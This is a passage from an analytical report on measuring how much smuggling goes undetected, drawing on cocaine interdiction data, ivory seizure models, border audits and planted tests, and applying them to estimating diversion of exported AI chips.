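The 87% measures the task force's success once its ships and planes are following a boat, and they follow very few. If the same rate applied in 2018, the 245 interceptions imply that the task force monitored about 280 of the 3,854 trips. McSweeney does not dispute such figures as a measure of how forces use scarce ships, but warns that readers mistake them for the share of all smuggling that the authorities stop.

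Shortages of ships and aircraft explain part of the difference. General John Kelly, then head of US Southern Command, told the Senate in March 2014 that his forces could not go after 74% of suspected maritime trafficking, in testimony reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Interdiction*. Forces intercepted 9.7% of logged trips that year, well below the remaining 26%, so either many pursuits failed or Kelly was counting a narrower set of trips.

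McSweeney treats the low interdiction rates at sea as evidence against the UN's 64.5%. The UN ratio is certainly too high, but a low rate at sea does not by itself disprove a much higher one worldwide, because police can also seize cocaine before and after it crosses the sea. If they seize 25% of it in South America, 8% of the rest at sea and 10% of what remains in the destination countries, the share that gets through is 0.75 × 0.92 × 0.90, or 62%, and the overall interdiction rate is 38%.

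McSweeney also argues that the UN undercounts seizures in the transit zone. Eighteen countries there reported 271 tonnes to the UN for 2012 to 2014, while the CCDB shows 525 tonnes removed. But the 18 don't include the United States, whose ships make many of the seizures at sea. The UN's *World Drug Report 2020*, as reproduced by Drug Policy Facts, says that most of the 254 tonnes the United States reported for 2018 was seized outside its mainland. Much of the difference may therefore be in the UN total as seizures reported by the United States.

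### The Homeland Security rate

DHS publishes an even lower figure, a "cocaine seizure effectiveness rate" of 2.98% for fiscal year 2021. DHS defines the rate as customs officers' cocaine seizures at official land border crossings compared with the estimated flow through those crossings. The U.S. Code requires much the same measure, dividing those officers' seizures by the flow through crossings on the Mexican and Canadian borders.

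DHS did not calculate it that way. Its officers seized 34,966 kg at all ports of entry in 2021, including seaports and airports, and the estimated total flow was 1,174,000 kg. Dividing one by the other gives 2.98%. At land crossings they seized only 10,739 kg, which is 0.9% of the same flow. A note in DHS's *Border Security Metrics Report* (2025) confirms that the rate uses both totals, because the Defense Intelligence Agency does not estimate the flow through land crossings separately. This is the newest edition available: GAO found that DHS had submitted no later one by May 2026. In tonnes, its recent figures are:

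| Fiscal year | Seized at all ports | Seized at land ports | Estimated flow | Published rate | Land seizures / total flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 40.5 | 9.0 | 849 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| 2020 | 19.3 | 7.0 | 905 | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 2021 | 35.0 | 10.7 | 1,174 | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| 2022 | 26.2 | 10.6 | 1,187 | 2.2% | 0.9% |

The published rate fell by a quarter from 2021 to 2022, although land seizures and the estimated flow each changed by only 1%. The whole drop came from seizures at seaports and airports, which the definition excludes. The last column is also not the rate the law requires, because some of the cocaine never goes near a land crossing. If half of it went near one, the correct figure for 2021 would be 1.8%.

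The DHS rate is also not a national interdiction rate, because it leaves out seizures by the Coast Guard, the Border Patrol and the police, and the flow estimate already excludes cocaine that authorities removed on the way. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) found that 19 of the 40 measures in the 2025 edition differ in scope or calculation from their legal definitions, and that DHS has no systematic process for checking the reliability of its data. One DHS table listed 5,218 maritime threats instead of 2,518.

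### Logged flow and American consumption

DHS acknowledges that the flow in the CCDB does not match government estimates of production and consumption. The gap is very large. For 2015, McSweeney cites a logged flow of 1,254 tonnes and an estimate by the research organisation RAND that Americans used about 108 tonnes. Some of the difference is easy to explain, because authorities removed or seized part of the flow:

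| Tonnes | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Logged flow through the transit zone | 652 | 1,254 |
| Removed in the transit zone | 174 | 335 |
| Seized at the southwestern border or inside the United States | 41 | 37 |
| Used in the United States | 143 | 108 |
| Remainder | 294 | 774 |

After adjusting for purity, the remainder for 2015 is still about 550 tonnes, assuming the logged cocaine was 75% pure and the consumption figure is for pure cocaine.

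McSweeney offers three possible explanations: traffickers may be holding stocks, more of the cocaine may be going on to Europe and Asia, and Americans may be using more than the surveys and models capture. Stocks can account for only a small part, because the remainders for 2011 to 2015 total about 2,370 tonnes, or 22 years of American consumption at the 2015 rate. Undercounted use is also a weak explanation, because Americans would have to use eight times the estimated amount to account for the 2015 remainder. Onward shipment is more plausible, and people in the transit countries use some cocaine, but together these would have to account for several times as much cocaine as Americans used.

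Other analysts blame the database. According to McSweeney, GAO and researchers at RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses have pointed to uncertainties and inconsistencies in its data. McSweeney replies that the vetting makes the database conservative and that its quality has improved since about 2015, when officials stopped mixing confirmed and suspected trips.

Production estimates support the critics. The Coast Guard's 8.2% for 2017 implies a logged flow of about 2,730 tonnes, while the UN estimated world production that year at 1,976 tonnes of pure cocaine. Even if the logged cocaine was only 76% pure, the recent average for the Americas outside North America, the transit zone alone would have carried about 2,075 tonnes of pure cocaine. That leaves nothing for South American users, loads that police seized before they reached the sea, or shipments by other routes. Older stock may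 explain some of the excess, and the UN figure may be too low, but it would have to be much too low to explain the rest.

The most likely reason is that analysts overestimate the loads of unsearched boats or log some boats that carried no cocaine. Both errors inflate the total, while unlogged container traffic and the spotlight effect lower it, so the true interdiction rate could be above or below the published one. If the true flow in 2017 was half the logged figure, the Coast Guard removed about 16% of the cocaine, still far short of the agencies' old goal of 50%.

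### The Coast Guard's record year

The choice of denominator affects how well agencies appear to perform. When the Coast Guard switched to the CCDB in 2009, GAO noted that the CCDB's flow estimates had historically been more than 60% higher than the old ones, which could make performance appear to have fallen. A 60% larger denominator lowers a rate of 16% to 10% even if nothing has changed at sea. McSweeney suggests that this is why other agencies kept using the older estimates for years.

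GAO found that the Coast Guard missed its removal rate target in every fiscal year from 2015 to 2024, even though it lowered the target three times. Officials told GAO that the rate does not capture their efforts well. They have introduced four new measures that focus on how effectively the service uses the ships and aircraft it has on drug patrol. These measures can help a commander decide where to send a cutter, but like the 87% figure, they cannot show how much cocaine gets through.

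Seizures have meanwhile recovered. The Coast Guard seized about 143 tonnes of drugs in fiscal year 2021, mostly cocaine, then 110 tonnes in 2023 and 128 tonnes in 2024. In fiscal year 2025 it seized nearly 510,000 pounds of cocaine, or about 231 tonnes, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard sets historic record with amount of cocaine seized in FY25* (2025). The Coast Guard compares this with an annual average of 167,000 pounds (about 76 tonnes), but the 2025 total is about 3% more than the 224 tonnes of 2017.

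The Maritime Executive's *US Coast Guard Reports Best Year Ever for Cocaine Interdiction* (2025) attributes the record 231-tonne catch to both heavier patrols and rising production. If the flow of cocaine was the same as in 2017, the catch was 8.5% of it. If the flow grew in line with the UN's production estimate, which roughly doubled between 2017 and 2024, the catch was about 4%.

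## Why detected cases are not a random sample

A list of detected cases does not give a fair picture of all diversion, because a shipment's chance of discovery depends on the goods, the route, the smuggler and who is looking. Suppose smugglers send 1,000 shipments of servers by air and 1,000 by sea, and officers discover 20% of the air shipments and 5% of the sea shipments. Of the 250 shipments they find, 80% went by air, although only half of all the shipments did. An analyst who measured the detection rate only at airports and divided 250 by 20% would estimate a total of 1,250 instead of 2,000. Statisticians call this error selection bias.

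### Where officers and reporters look

Agencies find more cases where they put more people, as the spotlight effect in the cocaine log shows. Nepal's police founded a wildlife-crime unit in 2010, which had seven staff in 2011 and 42 from 2013 onwards. *Evaluating the reliability of media reports for gathering information* (Paudel, Hinsley and colleagues, 2022) compares this growth with the unit's seizures in the capital.

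| Year | Seizures in Kathmandu | Operations across Nepal | Kathmandu seizures per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 16 | 18 | 0.9 |
| 2012 | 36 | 25 | 1.4 |
| 2013 | 30 | 29 | 1.0 |
| 2014 | 42 | 34 | 1.2 |
| 2015 | 37 | 52 | 0.7 |
| 2016 | 49 | 58 | 0.8 |

Seizures in Kathmandu tripled in five years, but so did operations, and seizures per operation were about the same at the end as at the start. Anyone who saw only the seizure counts would think the city's illegal trade had tripled. The per-operation comparison is rough because the unit began working outside the capital in 2013. The worldwide rise in tiger seizures is just as hard to interpret. An analyst at TRAFFIC, a group that monitors the wildlife trade, attributed it partly to better enforcement and partly to persistent or growing crime, according to Castanet's *Global tiger trafficking crisis worsens with nine big cats seized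 monthly*.

Lists that researchers compile from the press miss many of the cases that officers find. Paudel and colleagues checked 289 official seizures in Kathmandu between 2005 and mid-2017 against three national newspapers, which had missed 78% of them. The newspapers covered 57% of tiger seizures, 33% of rhino seizures and 9% of bear seizures, although the differences between species were not statistically significant for the three newspapers combined. They covered 9% of all seizures in 2006 and 38% in 2011, so a researcher who relied on them would have seen a fourfold rise even if the number of seizures had stayed the same. Over the whole period, yearly newspaper and official counts had a correlation of 0.87, so the newspapers tracked the direction of change fairly well but greatly understated the number of seizures.

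Reporters probably notice large cases more than small ones. Paudel and colleagues expected this but did not include weight or value in their regressions, and the number of people arrested, a crude stand-in for size, made no difference to coverage. The bias still seems likely for AI chips. The alleged $2.5 billion Supermicro scheme made international news, but a traveller with a few processors in a suitcase probably would not. If so, a list drawn from the press overstates the typical size of a case, and it misses a larger share of the trade when much of that trade moves in small lots.

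Press coverage can also influence where officers look next. In Nepal, news reports created the impression that tiger parts and rhino horn were the most traded wildlife products, and the government prioritized training officers to trace them. Traders also move orchids and medicinal plants in large volumes, but these get much less attention.

Detected cases also over-represent careless smugglers. Suppose there are 100 careless smugglers, each with a 50% chance of being caught in a year, and 100 careful ones, each with a 5% chance. Officers catch 55 people, or 27.5% of the total, and 50 of them are careless. Investigators therefore learn mostly about the careless group's methods. If the 55 leave the trade and nobody replaces them, officers can expect to catch about 30 of the remaining 145 the next year, or 20.5%, even though each smuggler's chance of being caught has not changed. Nobody can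 measure this bias directly, because that would require a sample of uncaught smugglers. The cocaine log's gap in coverage of container ships is a rough parallel.

### Late, duplicate and missing records

Counts of known cases for recent years tend to be too low because some cases surface late, as the long wait for the Supermicro indictment showed. Some ivory seizures are also reported late. Countries that belong to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, should report each one within 90 days to a worldwide database, the Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS). In July 2020 some key countries had still not sent their data for 2018 and 2019, and CITES (2020) postponed its estimate of the trend for those years. A fall in known cases over the latest year or two is therefore weak evidence of a fall in smuggling.

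Duplicate records push counts up. In 2016 the three Nepali newspapers carried 59 reports of 52 seizures, so a count of articles would have been 13% too high. Under the rules in UNODC's *Drug Trafficking and Cultivation* (2026), a raid that yields both cocaine and heroin counts once in the overall total and once under each drug, so the drug counts can add up to more than the number of raids. TRAFFIC's *Briefing Document* (2025) reports possible duplicates between ETIS and a second CITES database whose elephant records TRAFFIC had imported. Officers may also seize the same tusk more than once, because ivory sometimes leaks from insecure stockpiles back to traffickers (Underwood, Burn and Milliken, *Dissecting the Illegal Ivory Trade*, 2013).

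Uneven reporting makes some countries appear to have less illegal trade than they do. CITES has more than 180 members, but only 68 sent ETIS any data for 2023, according to CITES's *Report on the Implementation of Resolution Conf. 10.10 (Rev. CoP19)* (2025). Of these, 38 reported seizures and 30 reported that they had made none. Missing data from the other members could mean that officers found no ivory, that nobody looked for it, or that nobody submitted a report.

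Agencies also have an interest in which figures they use, as their slow move to the cocaine log and its larger denominator suggests. According to McSweeney, an official assessment of cocaine flows first used the log in 1997, twelve years before the Coast Guard measured its own performance by it. The delay may also have more ordinary reasons, such as wanting figures comparable with those of earlier years.

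An agency seeking a larger budget has a reason to announce every big seizure, but agencies can also have a reason not to publicize one. Paudel and colleagues suggest that authorities may leave some high-profile wildlife seizures out of the official record to protect their image.

### How smugglers adapt

Even an accurate detection rate goes out of date when smugglers respond to enforcement. Suppose they send 1,000 shipments a year over two routes. Officers watch route A closely and catch 30% of the shipments there, but they catch only 5% on route B. In the first year, 800 shipments take route A and 200 take route B. The smugglers then move half of the route A traffic to route B. A year later the officers shift their attention to route B, and the two catch rates swap.

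| Year | Shipments on A / B | Catch rate on A / B | Caught | True detection rate | Total estimated from the previous year's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 / 200 | 30% / 5% | 250 | 25% | – |
| 2 | 400 / 600 | 30% / 5% | 150 | 15% | 600 |
| 3 | 400 / 600 | 5% / 30% | 200 | 20% | 1,333 |

An analyst who applies each year's detection rate to the following year's cases would report that traffic fell to 600 and then more than doubled, although it was 1,000 throughout.

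Actual traffickers have much more room to move than this. American forces watch a transit zone of more than seven million square miles. McSweeney describes a 2001 study for the White House drug policy office, which found that military operations there had at most brief and local effects on US wholesale cocaine prices. Prices fell from about $46 a gram in 1991 to under $30 in 2000 while spending on interdiction rose. Rerouting would help explain why the effects were so brief, although the long fall in prices may have had other causes.

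Ivory traffickers have changed their routes and the size of their loads. Underwood and colleagues found that raw ivory used to pass through Europe on its way to Asia, but that direct shipment from Africa had become the norm. In 2011 small shipments of raw ivory fell sharply while medium and large ones increased, possibly because traffickers were combining tusks into bigger consignments. *Holding the Line* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes new routes through Laos and North Korea. Neither country reported any seizures of its own to ETIS between 1996 and 2011, so traffickers may now be moving ivory through places where the database has historically been weakest.

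Authorities in Laos do now find some ivory. *Is Ivory Trafficking on the Verge of Another Surge?* (Stiles, 2026) lists a seizure there among four major ones in 2026 and estimates that about 10% of all trafficked ivory is seized. Even if that estimate was right a few years ago, it may not hold for 2026 because of the new routes.

### Correcting ivory seizures for bias

Underwood and colleagues tried to remove as much of this bias as they could from the ETIS records. They took more than 11,000 seizures from 1996 to 2011, covering 68 countries, and sorted them into six classes: raw or worked (carved) ivory, each in small, medium or large shipments. Their model assumes that, for each country, year and class,

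expected reported seizures = illegal transactions × seizure rate × reporting rate

The seizure rate is the share of illegal transactions that a country's officers intercept, and the reporting rate is the share of those seizures that reach the database. Actual counts varied around the expected number more than the Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts, allows, so the researchers used the negative binomial distribution, which permits a wider spread.

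Nobody can observe either rate, so they looked for measurable stand-ins. They tried 14 and kept the four that together best explained the data:

| Stand-in | How it is calculated | Which rate it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement ratio | Of all seizures that involve a country, the share that its own officers made, in the previous year | Seizure rate |
| Rule of law | A World Bank governance score | Seizure rate |
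| CITES reporting score | Annual trade reports the country has filed, divided by its years of membership | Reporting rate |
| Data collection score | Share of the country's records that came from automated systems, reminders or visits by ETIS staff, instead of arriving unprompted | Reporting rate |

Two consignments from 2019 illustrate the law enforcement ratio. Officers in Singapore seized 8.8 tonnes of raw ivory bound from the Democratic Republic of the Congo for Vietnam. Vietnamese officers seized another 9.1 tonnes that had passed through Singapore undetected, according to CITES's *Report on the Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS)* (2022). Counting only these two consignments, Singapore's ratio would be one half. If Vietnam had also missed the second consignment, nobody would have known that Singapore missed it.

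The model sets ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the rate, equal to a weighted sum of the scores, which keeps s between 0 and 1. It estimates the weights and the number of transactions together. It can partly separate them because it makes transactions follow a smooth curve over time in each country, whereas the scores can jump from one year to the next. In Cameroon, for example, most reports came from campaign groups, but in 2004 the government sent its own. If a country's reported seizures rise in such a year and fall back the next, the model attributes most of the spike to better reporting. The data collection score had the largest effect of the four.

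In the following invented example, the raw counts rank two countries wrongly:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported seizures | 60 | 12 |
| Seizure rate | 30% | 10% |
| Reporting rate | 80% | 20% |
| Share of transactions that reach the database | 24% | 2% |
| Estimated transactions | 250 | 600 |

Country A has five times as much illegal trade as country B in the raw figures, but B has 2.4 times as much as A after the correction. B's officers made 60 seizures, compared with 75 in A, but only 12 of B's reached the database.

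Underwood and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between Cameroon and the United States. Cameroon reported far fewer small seizures of raw ivory than the United States, but it had very low seizure and reporting rates, while the United States sends ETIS routine, automated reports. After adjustment for these differences, the two countries had similar numbers of transactions from 1996 to 1998, and Cameroon had increasingly more after that.

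### Why the model gives trends and not totals

The invented example assumed that we knew the rates. If we halve both seizure rates, to 15% and 5%, the estimated transactions double, to 500 in A and 1,200 in B. The expected number of reported seizures is still 60 and 12, so the database cannot show which pair of totals is right. However, B has 2.4 times as many transactions as A in both versions. Underwood and colleagues therefore published an index, with 1998 set to 100, instead of a number of transactions. The index roughly tripled by 2011. That rise is consistent with officers seizing either a twentieth or a fifth of all ivory shipments, so it cannot test the 10% that Stiles gives.

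Comparisons between countries are also partly affected by this problem, because the seizure rate is not a linear function of the weighted sum. Suppose country B's weighted sum is 2 points lower than country A's. If A's seizure rate is 6.9%, B's is 1%, and A's officers are about seven times as effective. If A's rate is 65%, B's is 20%, and A's officers are only about three times as effective. The size of the correction therefore depends on the overall level of the seizure rates, which the seizure records do little to establish.

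Even an absolute number of transactions would not be enough to work out how many elephants poachers had killed, because the same ivory can be sold or shipped several times between the poacher and the final buyer. Some ivory comes from old stockpiles, and nobody knows how long traffickers take to assemble a large consignment. Only 47% of the records gave a weight.

The trends and rankings depend on further assumptions. In the model, weak rule of law lowers the seizure rate. If it also attracts traffickers, the extra traffic leads to more seizures, which partly hide how poor detection is, and the model will probably underestimate smuggling in badly governed countries. The model also gives each country a single seizure rate for all six classes, as if officers were equally likely to find a carved pendant in a tourist's luggage and four tonnes of tusks in a container. This matters for comparisons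 between classes, including the finding that small worked items made up over 70% of transactions while large raw shipments made up over 70% of the weight. The law enforcement ratio is calculated from detected cases, so a country through which nobody has ever traced any ivory does not get a low score and probably drops out of the analysis, as 28 countries with few recorded seizures did.

TRAFFIC, which runs ETIS, has since revised the method. One problem was that a country at the end of a route tends to have a high law enforcement ratio because shipments are less likely to leave it. To correct for this, the 2022 report to CITES replaces the rule-of-law score with a measure of each country's position in the trade chain. Its index, with 2008 set to 100, peaked in 2014 and 2015 and had fallen back to about its starting level by 2020. But the pandemic may have reduced smuggling, seizures and reporting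 together, and CITES considered it impossible to tell how much of the fall was real. When the analysts left out 2020, small and medium shipments of raw ivory showed a rising trend that peaked in 2019.

The 2025 report extends the series to 2023, with 21,395 records from 60 countries and territories. Small and medium raw shipments were still declining, but the declines in large shipments and in the total weight traded were levelling off. CITES advises caution, partly because only 34% of the records give both the weight and the number of pieces, and only about half include any information about the route, which analysts need for the law enforcement ratio.

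CITES uses the adjusted data to decide which countries need closer supervision. In 2022 it placed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and Vietnam in the most affected group. The country totals ETIS publishes online are unadjusted, and TRAFFIC has warned governments against relying on them alone.

### What export-control cases would need

A similar correction for diverted chips or chemicals would need far more cases than are publicly known for chips. The ivory model used more than 11,000 records, and its estimates for the latest years were still uncertain. A shared database would also cost money every year, and even the well-established ETIS faces a funding shortfall. TRAFFIC warned in 2025 that its funds would not fully cover operations beyond mid-2026.

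Governments would have to report in a common format and say so when they had found nothing. Each record would need the quantity, the dates of shipment and discovery, and every country the goods passed through. Knowing the route lets analysts count the shipments a country failed to stop as well as those it seized. If the Supermicro allegations are true, for example, the servers passed through Southeast Asia without being stopped by authorities there, which should lower the estimated seizure rate for the region.

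Analysts would also need proxies for detection effort, such as the number of export-control investigators, inspections of buyers' premises, or reporters covering the subject. These have to vary for reasons unrelated to smuggling. If the United States sends more inspectors to Malaysia because smuggling there is growing, known cases will rise for both reasons, and a model cannot easily separate the two effects. A hiring freeze that halves the number of inspectors everywhere would be more informative.

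The ivory model fits a smooth curve to each country, which would work badly for chips because smugglers may change countries within months of a new rule. The American licence requirement for Malaysia and Thailand, which took effect in November 2026, gave chip smugglers a reason to move elsewhere. In a model that assumes gradual change, a sudden move could look like a change in detection.

Even with all of this, the result would be a relative index, and analysts would need to measure at least one detection rate directly to convert it into a total. Suppose investigators in country A, from the invented example, ran test shipments and found that 12% ended up in the database, not the 24% assumed in the model. The estimate for A would double to 500 transactions and, if the ratio between the two countries held, the estimate for B would rise to 1,200 without any tests there.

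## Measuring the chance of detection directly

An analyst who knows the detection rate on one route or in one country can estimate the total number of cases there by dividing the known cases by that rate. Investigators can measure the rate without knowing the total. They can search a random sample of goods that already passed inspection, place orders that sellers ought to refuse, or count how often officers catch the same people when they try again.

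### Random checks at the border

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that inspects people and goods entering the country, ran a random check called the Compliance Examination programme, or COMPEX. Officers at a crossing let most travellers through and send suspicious ones for a longer, second inspection. Under COMPEX, a computer picked some cleared vehicles at random, and officers searched those thoroughly with a standard set of checks. Any violation they found was one the ordinary inspection had missed.

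GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* (2019) describes how CBP turned the results into a rate. Let K be the number of major violations, such as drug offences, that officers find in ordinary inspections. Let N be the number of travellers they clear without a second inspection, and r the rate of major violations in the random audits. Then:

interception rate = K / (K + r × N)

Suppose that 10 million travellers cross in a year. Officers send 500,000 of them for a second inspection and find 2,000 major violations. They then audit 20,000 of the other 9.5 million at random and find six more. The violation rate in the audit, r, is 0.03%, so officers missed about 2,850 violations, and the interception rate is 2,000 / 4,850, or 41%.

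The audits also show how well officers choose whom to search. In this example, searches find a violation in 0.4% of the people officers suspect and 0.03% of the people they don't, so the rate is about 13 times as high among suspects. But officers still miss more than half of the violations because they clear so many people.

Because the audits found only six violations, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the expected count runs from about 2.2 to 13.1, which puts the interception rate between 24% and 66%. DHS acknowledges that the estimate also assumes audits find every violation. If the audits missed half of the violations present, the true rate in the example would be 26%.

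DHS thinks the assumption is safer for customs checks at airports, where officers search all of a selected traveller's baggage, but it thinks selection is more likely to be truly random at vehicle lanes, where automated systems choose the cars. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) found that inspectors did not always follow the rules on whom to select or how thoroughly to search, so the statistics might not be reliable.

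CBP keeps its interception rate for vehicles secret. GAO disclosed only that the rate beat CBP's target every year from 2015 to 2018, and recommended a more ambitious target. CBP publishes the share of vehicles whose passengers comply with the law, which was above 99% in each of those years, but that share is almost useless for estimating interception. In the example above, 99.95% of travellers comply, and officers still miss 59% of the violations.

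CBP suspended COMPEX at land crossings in March 2020, when the pandemic cut travel. Officials told GAO that COMPEX would not run in fiscal year 2026 and that they did not know when it would resume.

### When a random sample finds nothing

Many audits of rare violations will find none. When n random checks find no violations, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^n. The upper limit is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n.

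If auditors make 300 random checks and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. That may be reassuring for a factory testing a batch of components, but it's almost useless at a border, where 1% of 9.5 million travellers would mean up to 95,000 violations. Officers who had found 2,000 violations by ordinary means could say only that they were intercepting at least 2% of the total.

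The rule requires a random sample and checks that detect every violation. If the checks detect only half of the violations, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Planted tests

Auditors can stage violations instead of searching for real ones. They place orders that sellers or regulators should refuse, or send forbidden items through a checkpoint, and count how many get through. Because they know exactly how many violations they staged, they can calculate the share that went undetected.

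GAO tested the licensing of dangerous radioactive materials this way in work it published in 2016. Its investigators submitted three applications that regulators should have rejected, but regulators refused only two and granted the third. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a similar test of companies that make DNA to order. They sent 38 companies orders that should have prompted a refusal or further questions, and 36 filled them.

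| Test | Attempts | Stopped | Share stopped | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive-material licences | 3 | 2 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| DNA synthesis orders | 38 | 2 | 5% | 0.6% to 18% |

The licensing test proves that a bad application can succeed, which may be all a regulator needs to know before fixing the process, but it gives very little evidence of how often one would. The DNA test is large enough to show that most of the companies were not stopping such orders at the time. The 5% of companies that stopped an order can't be read as the share of dangerous orders the industry would stop, because some companies sell far more DNA than others.

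Auditors may also be better or worse than real offenders at avoiding suspicion. They know which checks they are testing and can try again without fear of prison. If they are more skilful than the average smuggler, the test understates how many smugglers the checks would stop.

CBP runs planted tests at land crossings too. GAO counted 213 between fiscal years 2013 and 2018, including attempts to enter with fraudulent documents and to bring contraband past dogs and scanners. CBP had analysed only 78 of them in assessments that combined results from several ports, and the government withheld the results. Some types of test were too few to support a rate anyway. There were seven tests of radiation detection in six years. Even if officers had caught all seven, the chance of missing such an item could have been as high as 35%. (The rule of three would give 43%, but it is only accurate for larger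 samples.)

A planted test usually measures the chance of detection at one checkpoint, but diverted goods pass through several. Analysts have to combine the detection rates from every stage, as they would for cocaine that police can seize before, during and after its sea crossing. When a seller refuses an order, the case also becomes known only if the seller reports it.

Refused buyers can also go elsewhere. If every seller independently refuses 80% of bad orders, a buyer who approaches five sellers has a 67% chance of finding one who accepts. The refusal rate per order can therefore be high even when most determined buyers succeed.

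### Learning from people who try again

US officials have mostly relied on repeat attempts to estimate how many people cross the border illegally. Suppose that N people try to cross, officers catch each with probability P on every attempt and send them back, and everyone caught tries again until they succeed. Officers make PN arrests in the first round, P²N in the second, P³N in the third, and so on. Every arrest after the first round is a repeat. The repeats add up to P times all the arrests, so their share of arrests equals the chance of arrest on each attempt.

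Some people give up after an arrest. If a proportion D of them do so each time, the repeat share R falls to P × (1 − D), and therefore:

P = R / (1 − D)

*Estimating Illegal Migrant Inflow* (Burns, 2015) gives an example from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a federally funded research organisation. Officers make 50 arrests. Thirty of the people arrested give up and 20 try again. Officers catch 10 of those 20, so the chance of arrest is 50%. The formula gives the same result: R, the share caught again, is 10/50, and D, the share who give up, is 30/50, so P = 0.2 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

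The number who got in is the number of arrests multiplied by (1 − P) / P, which here gives 50. An analyst who ignored the people who gave up would have estimated P at 20% and the number of successful entries at 200.

Officers can observe R because they take fingerprints. They can't observe D, so IDA estimated it from a Mexican survey that asks people the United States has just sent back whether they intend to cross again. Burns notes that some people decline to answer, some may lie, and the survey misses people the authorities return to the interior of Mexico.

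IDA completed its study in 2016 at the request of DHS. DHS did not publish it, but the press obtained the results. The catch rates and entry counts below come from Fox News' *Key findings from major report on US border security*, and the share who gave up comes from *Illegal Immigration Outcomes US Southern Border*, an article by one of the study's leaders.

| | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave up after arrest | 11% | 60% |
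| Chance of arrest between official crossings | 36% | 54% |
| Chance of arrest at official crossings | 24% | 39% |
| Successful illegal entries | 1.9 million | 200,000 |

The result depends heavily on the survey. The figures for arrests between crossings imply that R, the share of arrests that were repeats, fell from about 32% in 2005 (0.36 × 0.89) to 22% in 2015 (0.54 × 0.40). Taken alone, that fall would suggest that officers were getting worse at catching people. IDA found an improvement because the survey showed that far more people were giving up.

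The estimate also became more sensitive to errors in D as D rose. If 55% of people gave up in 2015 instead of 60%, the chance of arrest was 48%, and if 65% did, it was 62%. Fox News quoted a DHS spokeswoman who called the analysis incomplete and "a work in progress".

Still, IDA's approach corrects a serious fault in the Border Patrol's measure, which divides arrests by the crossings that agents see or infer from footprints and sensors. For 2011, DHS gives an observed rate of 79.8% and a repeat-attempt estimate of 42.3%. Most of the difference is probably due to crossers nobody noticed. Logged smuggling trips are an incomplete denominator for the same reason.

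The model fitted later years badly. It assumes that nearly everyone is trying to avoid arrest, but a growing share of the people crossing were families, children and asylum seekers, many of whom sought out an officer. The survey data come from Mexicans, who made up 92% of arrests on the southwestern border in 2009 and 6% in 2022. For 2018 and 2019, the model's estimate of successful entries was lower than the number agents had observed, which implied a negative number of undetected entries. DHS reported zero and called this a limitation of the model.

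GAO criticised DHS in June 2026 for relying on a model that DHS had not properly assessed since developing it in 2016. The survey did not run in 2021 and 2022 because of the pandemic, so DHS could not apply the model to those years and reported agents' observations instead. The survey has since resumed, but DHS's draft estimate for 2023 uses older survey data. DHS has considered switching to a simulation that CBP built from sensor and patrol data, but DHS thinks the simulation overestimates how many people agents see crossing but fail to catch.

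Differences between people can also bias the estimate. In the earlier example of careless and careful smugglers, officers catch 55 of 200, or 27.5%, and 50 of the 55 are careless. If all 55 try again, officers will catch about 25 of them, so the repeat-attempt method would give an estimate of 46%. This is too high because the people who try again after an arrest are mostly careless. Capture-recapture models, which also use repeat arrests, have the same problem.

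This method would be hard to use for diverted goods. A company that loses one shipment can reappear under a new name, and it has no fingerprints to identify it, so investigators would have to trace owners, addresses and bank accounts to recognise it. There are also no surveys that ask smugglers whether they plan to continue.

### Why chip inspections do not give a detection rate

The US government already inspects some exported chips through end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that controlled goods are where the buyer said they would be. CNAS reported in 2025 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. It also said that Chinese law and a US–China agreement reportedly limit BIS investigations inside China.

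With so few officers, BIS sensibly sends them where it suspects trouble. But the failure rate from targeted checks does not apply to other buyers. Suppose there are 1,000 sites abroad, of which 100 look suspicious. Officers visit 50 of the suspicious ones and find chips missing from 15, or 30%. Applying that rate everywhere would give 300 sites with missing chips. If chips are missing from only 1% of the other 900, the real number is 39.

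The estimate can also be too low. If smugglers take care to use respectable-looking buyers, officers could visit suspicious sites, find little wrong and conclude that diversion is rare. An analyst can't tell which error is larger without visits to some ordinary sites chosen at random.

### What a random audit of exported chips would show

Random checks on exports have a legal precedent. Under *19 U.S.C. § 1646b*, customs officers must randomly inspect cars leaving the United States to see whether they are stolen.

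For chips, auditors would first need a list of serial numbers and owners to sample from. CNAS has recommended that BIS require companies to notify it of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip, which would supply most of the list. The auditors would then visit each selected chip, read its serial number and confirm that it works. The share they couldn't find would be an estimate of the share diverted, after allowing for chips that owners had scrapped, sent for repair or lawfully moved.

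The usual formula for the sample size is n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / e², where q is the share the auditors expect to find missing and e is the margin of error they will accept. Suppose companies have exported 5 million H100-equivalents to countries other than China. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled would then be 13.2% of the total, and its range of 290,000 to 1.6 million would be 6% to 32%. To measure a share of 13.2% to within three percentage points, auditors would need to check about 490 chips. That would give a range of roughly 510,000 to 810,000, much narrower than Epoch AI's.

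Finding no missing chips would be informative, unlike finding nothing at the border. If auditors checked 300 chips and every one was in place, the rule of three would put diversion below 1%, or 50,000 H100-equivalents, which is about a sixth of Epoch AI's low estimate.

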